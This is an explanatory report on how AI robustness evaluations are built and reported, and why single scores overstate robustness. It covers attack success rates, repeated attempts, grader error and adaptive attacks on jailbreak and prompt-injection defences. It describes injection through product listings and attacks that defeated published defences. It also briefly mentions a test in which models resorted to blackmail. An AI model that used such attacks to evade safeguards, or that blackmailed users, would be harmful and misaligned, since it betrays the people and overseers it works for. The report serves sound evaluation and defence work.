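# Why scores alone overstate the robustness of AI systems, and what an evaluation report should contain

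## What a robustness claim says and what a score leaves out

Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. For example, a driving system is robust to fog if it still recognises pedestrians in fog, and a chatbot is robust to manipulation if it keeps refusing harmful requests when users disguise them. Developers, independent testing organisations and government institutes measure robustness with structured tests called evaluations, and they often report the result as a single percentage. Companies include these percentages in the documents they publish with new models, and buyers and regulators use them to judge whether a system is safe enough.

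No shared standard determines what an evaluation report includes or leaves out, according to evaluators in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This makes a percentage score hard for readers to interpret, and there is reason to think the score will usually make the system look better than it is.

### The parts of an evaluation

An online retailer might use an AI agent for customer service. An agent is a language model that can act through software tools, in this case to look up orders, read product listings and issue refunds. The vendor advertises that the agent "blocks 98% of attacks". An attack might come from a customer who poses as a store manager to get a refund, or from a marketplace seller who hides an instruction in a product's name, where the agent will read it while helping a customer. Security researchers call the seller's method indirect prompt injection.

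Several components produce that 98%. Most of their names appear in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The model is the trained network that produces text. The scaffold consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that make the model an agent. A test item, or task, might be a product listing with a hidden instruction to refund $200, together with a definition of success. The harness is the software that runs the test. It loads a copy of the order database, starts the conversation, connects the agent to its tools and records what happens. The grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the attack worked. The metric turns the grader's verdicts into a number, here the share of attacks that failed.

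Changing any of these parts can change the score even if the model stays the same. For example, one grader might read the agent's last message, an apology that it cannot issue the refund, and record a blocked attack, while another might check the database and find that the refund went out two steps earlier. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its scaffold working together, so a 98% score for the agent is not a score for the model alone.

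### Robustness to what

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate attempts to cause wrong or unwanted behaviour, while non-adversarial robustness concerns changes that nobody intends as an attack, such as image noise, poor light or a worn sensor.

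Agents face different non-adversarial changes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make tools time out, reorder the fields that a database returns, or reword a request from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". They divide the agent's success rate under the change by its normal success rate and cap the result at 1. An agent that completes 40% of its tasks in both conditions scores 1, while one that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. The ratio measures stability rather than competence, so a reader also needs both success rates. The vendor's 98% covers only attacks, so the agent could block every attack and still fail when the order system changes its date format.

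Even a result about attacks holds only for the conditions of the test. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the text of each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Their prompts gave the model a personality and were not designed to affect safety. Against Meta's Llama-2-7B, one attack succeeded on 2% of harmful requests under the default setting and on 58% when the prompt made the model "conscientious". The same prompt added only 4 and 0 percentage points to the success rates of two other attacks. Against Llama-3.1-8B, another personality reduced one attack's success rate from 54% to 2%. These are small, older models, and results for current ones may vary less. Still, a vendor who tested Llama-2-7B against the first attack in the default setting could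 truthfully have advertised that the model blocked it 98% of the time, although an ordinary change of role reduced that figure to 42%.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines robustness mathematically, relative to stated conditions. Let μ be the distribution of tasks, D the set of changes a system must withstand, ε the performance loss the claim tolerates on a task, and δ the share of tasks that may lose more than that. The system is robust if, for every change in D, performance stays within ε of its normal level on at least a share 1 − δ of tasks drawn from μ. If D contains every conceivable change, the claim is false because some change will break more than a share δ of the tasks. (The theorem as printed requires only that a change break some tasks, which is enough when δ is zero; a claim that allows 2% of tasks to fail is disproved only by a change that breaks more than 2%.) A robustness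 claim that leaves μ or D unspecified is incomplete because nobody can determine whether it is true.

### From a score to a claim

Owotogbe and colleagues define a complete robustness claim as one that identifies a system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions under which it will do so, and the acceptance criterion. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the test images carry random noise of a stated severity. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on robustness under the EU's AI Act, separates robustness "of what" from robustness "to what". It also says that the acceptable threshold depends on the setting, with less room for error in a system that supports clinical decisions.

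With invented details, the vendor's 98% might become:

> With the retailer's own system prompt and refund tools, version 4.1 of the agent (built on the 3 August 2026 model snapshot) issues no refund that violates store policy for at least 98% of 500 attacker goals. The attacker controls the text of one product listing, knows which defence the agent uses and has ten attempts per goal. The evaluators check the order database to see whether a refund went out. Under the same settings, the agent completes at least 95% of ordinary customer requests.

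Set against this version, the bare number leaves a good deal open.

| Element | What "blocks 98% of attacks" leaves open |
|---|---|
| System | Which version of the model, with which prompts, tools and filters |
| Behaviour | Whether "blocks" means that the agent refused, that no refund went out, or that a filter raised an alarm |
| Attacker | Whether customers, sellers or both attack, and what they know about the defence |
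| Attempt budget | Whether the attacker had one try per goal or a thousand |
| Operating conditions | Whether the tester used a default system prompt or the retailer's |
| Test items | Which goals, and how many: 49 of 50 and 980 of 1,000 both come to 98% |
| Grader | Who or what decided, and how often it errs |
| Cost to ordinary users | How many harmless requests the defence stops |

The last row is easy to forget, but an agent that refuses every request blocks 100% of attacks and does no useful work. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often PIGuard would disrupt legitimate tasks on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. PIGuard is a small classifier that screens what an agent's tools return and flags suspected injections. At its default setting, it flagged 11% of harmless tool outputs. Because one flag is enough to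 stop a task, 20.9% of tasks would have failed without any attack.

### Why missing standards push scores upward

Missing standards tend to make reports overstate robustness, so the errors don't average out across many reports. This is because a weak test and a robust system both produce few failures. Suppose a determined attacker could achieve 20% of the harmful goals against the retailer's agent, but the tester's attacks find only one in ten of those openings. The test then records success on 2% of goals, and the vendor reports 98% blocked where a stronger tester would have reported 80%. As long as the grader is right, this error can only overstate robustness, because every success the test records is a real weakness and the tester may have missed others.

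Liu's results show how much a score can depend on the choice of test. With false alarms held at 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a public collection of emails, tables and code with attacks inserted. It caught 52.7% when Liu hid attacks in τ-bench's product names, and 2.1% in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle banking, travel and office work. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which made BIPIA an easy test for it. Liu treats even these detection rates as upper bounds, because the attacks were fixed in advance and nobody adapted them to the detector. A poorly matched test can also make a detector look worse. Horizon-Labs' detector caught every injection in τ-bench and 82.2% in AgentDojo, but only 37.7% in BIPIA. Without a standard, Horizon-Labs is free to publish the τ-bench score and omit the BIPIA one.

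Testers have the same freedom in choosing settings. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that include the prompt, the model, the sampling settings, the number of retries and the metric, and notes that they multiply. If a tester tries ten configurations that each truly block 90% of attacks, and runs 100 attacks on each, the best of the ten will score about 94% on average through luck alone. The tester could report only that result without saying anything false. Real differences between settings widen the range of scores to choose from. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, attack success was 14% by default and ranged from 4% to 64% across 15 role prompts of the kind that users share online.

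In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) looked for this sort of selection in published scores. They tested six embedding models, which convert text into numbers for search and comparison, on 11 datasets with about 40 plausible prompts each, and compared the results with the officially reported scores. For most models, the reported scores tended to lie above the median, though some lay far below it. A developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development, so they do not infer cheating. The study covers the task performance of small models, so it supports the idea that such selection occurs but does not measure how large the effect is in attack tests.

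Vendors gain from reporting good scores, and often nobody outside the company checks them. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, found a third-party evaluation in eight of them. Outside evaluators also depend on the company for access and time. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a model called Astra but received four. Shorter tests are usually weaker, and under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

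Comparing developers' scores with other people's is the nearest we have to a direct check on this incentive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research in which third parties often obtained substantially lower scores than developers had reported. That gap fits the argument, but the research covers benchmarks in general, and third parties may also be less skilled at getting the best out of a model. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 100,000 published results and found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measurement. In 94 of them the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold, which could reflect imprecise measurement as easily as bias. They also found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks but 0.8% on safety benchmarks, so the incentive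 has less influence where outsiders already test.

Evaluations can also understate robustness, because some researchers gain from a striking failure. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues ends that people do not want. The institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdote, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated interpretations. In one well-known example, Anthropic researchers gave models a fictional user's emails and closed off one option after another until the models resorted to blackmail. The lead author, Aengus Lynch, defended the design as a deliberate demonstration of what the risks look like. Such a demonstration can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Faulty tasks and graders can also make scores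 too low. Overstated robustness is therefore most plausible where a developer or vendor has chosen the test and publishes its own low failure rate.

### Reproducible, comparable, valid, unaltered

Better reporting can fix several distinct defects in evaluation results. A result is reproducible if another party with the same materials can rerun the test and get the same answer, apart from chance variation. Two results are comparable if their test conditions are similar enough that a difference in scores reflects a difference between the systems. A result is valid for a claim if the test measures what the claim asserts. A result is unaltered if the published number and the records behind it are exactly what the run produced.

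Liu has published code that reproduces PIGuard's 95.1%, but the score is not valid evidence that PIGuard protects a customer-service agent. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, reduces validity to three questions: what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Here the claim is about an agent's tool outputs, but the test used material that resembled the detector's training data. The results on actual agent benchmarks, 52.7% and 2.1%, show that the 95.1% does not support the claim.

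A reproducible result can also fail to be comparable. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks and calculated how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between the things on the leaderboard, where 1 means a perfectly dependable ranking. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold the figure lay between 0.935 and 0.994. For the models themselves, considered apart from any one scaffold, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. More test items cannot close that gap. As their number grows without limit, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

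σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold) / n],

where σ² stands for variance and n is the number of scaffolds. The second term in the denominator reflects how much better some models do in some scaffolds, and only additional scaffolds shrink it. A retailer can rely on such a leaderboard to choose between complete agents, but not to predict which model would do best inside a scaffold of its own.

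Scores for defences against attacks are also hard to compare. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that its robustness figures for 12 defences are not necessarily comparable, because no unified evaluation procedure covers them all. Developers do not always rerun their rivals' systems either. Of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed*, 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports.

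An unaltered result may still be invalid. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts that Meta submitted an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversational style, to the public leaderboard LM Arena, but released a substantially different version. The score was misleading because it belonged to a model that the public could not download.

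A sound test can be impossible to repeat if nobody recorded the settings. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed for a rerun, such as the limit on output length or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside party both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of these details on average and the developers supplied 0.0%. A score reported without its settings may still be correct, but an outsider who reruns the test and gets a different number cannot tell whether the original score was wrong or the settings were different.

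## Stating what the success rate counts

The vendor's claim to block 98% of attacks amounts to an attack success rate of 2%. This rate is the share of harmful goals for which a test produced the unwanted behaviour. A goal is the outcome an attacker wants, such as a $200 refund that store policy forbids, and a tester may try for it once or several hundred times. The 2% therefore depends on the number of attempts, the rule for combining them into one verdict per goal, and how often the grader errs. As a result, an attacker can find it much easier to get a refund from one agent than from another with the same 2% score.

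### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack achieves a goal picked at random from a stated population of goals, under stated conditions and by a stated definition of success. Testers never observe that probability directly, so they use a list of perhaps 50 or 500 goals in place of the population and a grader in place of the definition.

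A comparison is sound if the underlying quantities match, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each test measures its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity. Their example of a mismatch is a medical study that compares the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after the old one. The new treatment could look better even if it worked no better, because its patients have had one less year to die. A larger study would not fix this, and neither would a confidence interval, which accounts only for chance.

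A success rate can mislead if the test includes requests that the model is allowed to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten requests that an earlier study of jailbreaks (attacks in which a user tries to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse) had filed under OpenAI's ban on political activities. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, arguably break it for seven, and not break it for two. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% in this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. Some of those successes may be answers that the policy permits.

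### One attempt or several hundred

More attempts raise the success rate even when the attack gets no better. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, a 63% chance in 100, and a 98% chance in 392.

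The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. The comparison reported a success rate of 0.89 for the researchers' own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for a rival, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, both against Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. For their own method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that response passed the grader. For the rival, they collected a single final response. So 0.89 estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often one response does. These figures don't show which method is more effective. A fairer test would have collected 392 responses to each request for the rival as well.

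Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition alone. They sent Llama 2 7B 160 supposedly harmful requests without any attack, drew 50 responses to each with highly random output settings, and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The study that compiled the requests had reported 31% for a single response and 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods, which also had about 50 tries. Because the 83% and the 88% come from different graders, the small gap between them means little. But most of the other methods scored below 60% on this model, so some elaborate attacks may achieve less than repetition.

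The formula holds for one goal at a time, and goals differ in difficulty, so the average single-attempt rate doesn't determine how often an attacker succeeds with more attempts. Suppose an attacker who gets one attempt at each of 100 goals has a 4% success rate against both agent X and agent Y. Against X, the attacker always succeeds at four goals and never at the other 96, while against Y, each attempt at any goal has a 4% chance of success. With ten attempts per goal, the rate stays at 4% for X but rises to about 34% for Y, and with a hundred attempts it reaches about 98% for Y.

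In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for this variation by giving each goal its own success probability. The single-attempt rate is the average of those probabilities, and the rate at N attempts is the expected share of goals with at least one success. In their tests on GPT-4.1-mini, the Augmentation attack had a lower success rate than the ADV-LLM attack at one attempt but a higher one at 15.

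They describe the spread of probabilities with a Beta distribution, a two-parameter curve on the range from 0 to 1. They then derive that, for large N, the share of goals the attacker has not achieved shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many goals are nearly impossible. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts would cut that share to a tenth. Using 100 attempts per goal, they predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. A tester with limited funds can therefore estimate the risk from a persistent attacker, although the fitted curve applies only to the attack, model, grader and goals that produced it.

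### Counting goals or counting attempts

Developers also differ in the unit they count. For each of its own adaptive tests of prompt injection, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. In the coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended thinking on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%) had at least one success. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, we would expect about 27 to have one, so the successes must have been concentrated in some scenarios. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

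The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In the same computer-use test, attackers of the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of attempts with thinking on and 6.21% with it off, but in 7 of 14 scenarios with thinking on and 9 of 14 with it off. Thinking appears to make the model less robust when attempts are counted and more robust when scenarios are counted, although with so few scenarios a difference of two could be chance. The share of attempts is the main figure for a retailer that expects many attackers to make one attempt each, while the share of scenarios is more useful to one worried about a single persistent attacker.

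Many published figures don't show how attack success grows with repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic's did. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, on average, 3.77% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own test environments. Anthropic tested the same model on a benchmark that it and other developers had built with the security company Gray Swan, and reported success rates of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. All three figures can be correct because they differ in the test used or the number of attempts allowed.

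Testers who use several variants of an attack must also choose whether to report the best single variant's success rate or the share of goals that at least one variant achieves. If ten variants each succeed on 5% of goals, and no two succeed on the same goal, the best variant scores 5%, but an attacker who tries all ten achieves half of the goals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use the term "Top-1" for both calculations. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a developer who sees only the best variant's rate may block the goals that variant achieved and miss others that different variants can still achieve. It recommends reporting the distribution of success across all the variants.

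### When the grader is wrong

The calculations so far assume a grader that makes no mistakes. With an imperfect grader and one attempt per goal, the rate that a test will show on average is

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Here a is the true success rate, the share of attacks that succeed by the stated definition. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those successes that the grader marks as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that the grader marks as successes.

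Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that two systems' measured success rates may not be comparable even when the grader is equally accurate on both. In their example, half of all attacks truly succeed against each system, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. When a = 0.5, accuracy equals (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, so an accuracy of 80% means that TPR − FPR = 0.6. The measured rate equals (TPR + FPR) / 2, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for one system and 1.20 for the other. Solving for TPR and FPR gives the following results per 100 attacks.

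| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeed | 50 | 50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes marked as successes | 38 | 45 |
| Failures marked as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

The systems are equally vulnerable, but system 2 looks worse by 14 points because the grader misses fewer of its failures and raises more false alarms on it. Changing the grader can also reverse which of two real systems looks more vulnerable. In an experiment described by Chouldechova and colleagues, one attack had a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based grader. When scored by a grader built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%.

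False positives inflate the measured success rate most when a system is robust, because nearly all the attacks on it fail. If 2% of attacks succeed and the grader catches every one, but also counts 3% of the failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is about 4.9%. Missed successes lower the measured rate. If the true rate were 4% and the grader overlooked half of the forbidden refunds, the measured rate would be the vendor's 2%.

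The more attempts an evaluation makes per goal, the more likely it is to record a false success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a grader that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, would report success on 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts each, even if no attack worked. For a retail agent that faces ten attempts per goal, a false positive rate of only 0.2% would produce false successes on about 2% of goals, which is the most that a 98% claim allows.

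*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the errors of four automated graders by comparing their verdicts with human labels on 6,642 responses that five kinds of attack had drawn from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. Their accuracy also varied by model. On responses to unmodified requests, one grader was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model. In one comparison, the attack Best-of-N had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful.

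The coin-flip result probably makes graders look worse than they are in a full test run. The human labels cover only responses that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, so they leave out most of the plain refusals that graders handle easily. They also leave out any successful attacks that this other grader missed.

### How far the procedure can move a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues varied both the grader and the attempt budget. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 harmful requests, and used three graders. The first looks for standard refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. The second is a classifier that earlier researchers trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which uses a written rubric to score whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing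 it is. The table shows average success rates over the three models for some of the attacks and for all eight.

| Attack type | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Model with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource language attack ranks first of the eight under two of the graders and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of its final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely restated the request. A restated request contains no refusal phrase, but it gives the attacker nothing. The classifier scores DeepInception far lower than the rubric does and the language attack far higher, so the two graders differ in more than strictness. Some of these gaps may be errors, while others may reflect different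 definitions of success. Only independent human labels could distinguish the two, and the study has none.

Changing the attempt budget also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, with the rubric grader, a rewriting attack scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception scored 32% with one response. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The new settings also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

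In a separate experiment, they sent Llama 2-7B the 50 requests unchanged, 100 times each. With a single response per request, all three graders had recorded a success rate of zero. With 100 responses, the rates were 100%, 80% and 50%, and an informal manual review found a rate of about 42%. A report based on single responses could have given this model a perfect score, even though it would comply with nearly half of the requests if a user kept asking.

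The models are small and well behind current ones, and the test used only 50 requests. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment or test for statistical significance, and nobody has checked the rubric grader's accuracy in this setting. The results are good evidence that the procedure can reverse a ranking, but they do not show how often it does so for current agents.

### Correcting for grader error

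A tester who knows a grader's error rates can undo the bias on average. Rearranging the grader formula gives

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system 1 in the example above, this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, which recovers the true rate of 0.5. The tester estimates TPR and FPR by having people label a sample of responses and comparing their labels with the grader's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this method and how to calculate confidence intervals.

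The correction can widen a false gap between systems if the tester uses one pair of error rates for all of them. Averaging the two systems in the example gives a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. With those figures, the corrected success rates are 0.38 and 0.62, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies the mismatch, and a weaker grader magnifies it more because the divisor is smaller.

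This happened with real data in Fiedler (2026). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from an exam-style benchmark, where Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Grades from Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction with shared error rates, Gemma was 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. TPR − FPR was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, against 0.38 for Qwen's. A different correction, which used human labels for each model separately, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. The algebra is the same for grading attacks as for grading exam answers. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's error rates for each system and weakening the claim when TPR − FPR is low, since no correction can fully make up for a poor grader.

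### Two reports that leave the ranking open

Even with a perfect grader and identical goals, a buyer may be unable to rank two agents if their attackers had different numbers of attempts. Suppose report A lists a 4% attack success rate for one agent with a single attempt per goal, and report B lists 12% for another agent within ten attempts per goal. The rate in report B is three times as high, but the attacker had ten times as many attempts.

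For a fair comparison, the buyer needs the single-attempt rate for B's agent. Let qᵢ be the probability that one attempt achieves goal i. The single-attempt rate, m, is the average of qᵢ over all goals. If attempts are independent and each goal's probability stays the same throughout, the 12% in report B is the average of 1 − (1 − qᵢ)^10 over all goals.

The upper bound on m holds because ten attempts at a goal are at least as likely as one to produce a success. For every goal, 1 − (1 − qᵢ)^10 ≥ qᵢ, and averaging both sides over the goals gives 0.12 ≥ m. The single-attempt rate equals 12% if every attempt succeeds on 12% of the goals and no attempt succeeds on the rest.

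For the lower bound, note that the curve 1 − (1 − q)^10 rises steeply at first and then flattens, which makes it concave. The average of a concave function is never greater than the function's value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so

0.12 ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^10.

Rearranging gives m ≥ 1 − 0.88^(1/10) ≈ 0.0127. The single-attempt rate is this low if all the goals are equally hard.

The single-attempt rate for B's agent therefore lies between about 1.3% and 12%. Report A's 4% falls inside that range, so either agent could be more robust. Converting report A's figure to ten attempts does not settle the question, because by the same reasoning its agent's ten-attempt rate could be anywhere from 4% to about 34%, a range that includes report B's 12%. In general, a success rate of R within K attempts implies a single-attempt rate between 1 − (1 − R)^(1/K) and R.

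If the attacker learns from failed attempts, as in an adaptive test, the lower bound no longer holds, because the first attempt might never succeed. The upper bound still holds, because a success on the first attempt is also a success within ten. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. If report B's test covered 100 goals, the 95% confidence interval around its 12% success rate runs from about 7% to 20%.

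The success rate over several attempts is an upper bound on the single-attempt rate, which is sometimes enough to rank two systems tested with different numbers of attempts. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic found that attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with one attempt, and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. The single-attempt rate for Opus 5 therefore cannot exceed 2.0%, and Anthropic measured it at 0.2%. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it tested its own model without additional safeguards, whereas Sol's public service may have included some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, calls that model the company's most robust on this benchmark so far.

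### The fields to report

Report B's evaluators could have settled the ranking by also publishing the success rate of their first attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several attempt budgets and sending the unmodified requests as many times as the attack budget allows. They also ask evaluators to record the grader's version and save the responses so that others can grade them again. Measuring a grader's true positive rate on a robust system takes extra work because real successes are rare, and evaluators may have to stage some.

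The table lists the fields a reader needs in order to tell what a success rate counts, with invented entries for the retailer's agent.

| Field | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal set | The goals, how the evaluators chose them, and the rule each would break | 500 refunds, each with the store rule that forbids it |
| Success definition | What must happen for an attack to count, including any score threshold | A forbidden refund appears in the order database |
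| Attempt budget | Attempts per goal, when the attacker stops, and whether later attempts build on earlier ones | Up to ten, stopping at the first success; the attacker sees the agent's replies |
| Aggregation rule | How attempts become a verdict on each goal, and how verdicts become a rate | A goal counts if any attempt succeeds, and all goals have equal weight; 0.4% after one attempt, 1.0% after three, 1.8% after ten |
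| Grader error for each system | TPR and FPR on responses from that system that people have labelled, with the number of responses | For this agent, the database check caught 79 of 80 forbidden refunds that staff had staged, and flagged none of 2,000 clean runs |

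## Testing under conditions as hard as the claim

The vendor's fuller claim is that an attacker who knows which defence the retailer's agent uses, and has ten attempts per goal, achieves at most 2% of goals. An evaluator who runs a list of published attacks once has tested the agent against a weaker attacker than that. In ordinary use, a test with only one wording of each request is likewise too easy if the claim covers customers who phrase requests in their own words. Even a test with the right conditions may have too few trials to support the stated threshold.

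### What a fixed set of attacks measures

In a fixed test, every system faces the same attacks, written without knowledge of its defences. A low attack success rate shows that the system resists those attacks, but it is weak evidence about others, because a defence can block a known attack by recognising its wording, and an attacker can change the wording.

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. According to NIST's *Technical Blog*, its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the office tasks in AgentDojo and tried them on the others. The strongest known attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which the team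 had not designed them for.

A low attack success rate in a fixed test may not be due to the defence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence added to that model would appear to work. A report on a defence should therefore also give the attack's success rate without it.

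### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

Researchers first met this problem with adversarial examples, images altered to make a classifier give the wrong label while looking unchanged to people. The usual attack computes a gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, then takes a small step in that direction and repeats. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness. The standard attack then failed even though adversarial images still existed. New attacks that worked around this defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. One of the two remaining defences, which trained the classifier on adversarial images, still had 47%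 accuracy under attack on a collection of small photographs.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs of a faulty test. An attack should succeed more often when the attacker can alter the image more, and it should always succeed when there is no limit on the alteration. If it doesn't, the attack is probably stuck, and its failures are weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

By 2020, the developers of nearly all new defences were running adaptive tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still lowered the accuracy of all 13 defences they selected, using only well-known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. So mentioning an adaptive test in a report does not show that the test was strong.

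In the same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein took a more standardised approach with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and has no settings for the tester to tune. According to Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 defended models, and in all but one case they measured lower accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Although its procedure is fixed, AutoAttack searches for new images against each classifier, so it is much harder to pass than a fixed list of images.

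### Twelve language-model defences

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported a similar exercise for language models. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers adapted the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, and their success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the detector that did so well on material like its own training data, resisted somewhat better than the other detectors, but attacks still succeeded 71% of the time.

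These figures show what a well-equipped attacker can do. The researchers used a lot of computing power, and in the detector tests their attack program received the detector's confidence score, which a marketplace seller would not normally see. The 71% figure is therefore not a forecast of how often sellers will succeed against a retailer. But the results do refute any claim that these defences withstand attackers in general, and they make the original near-zero rates poor evidence even for narrower claims.

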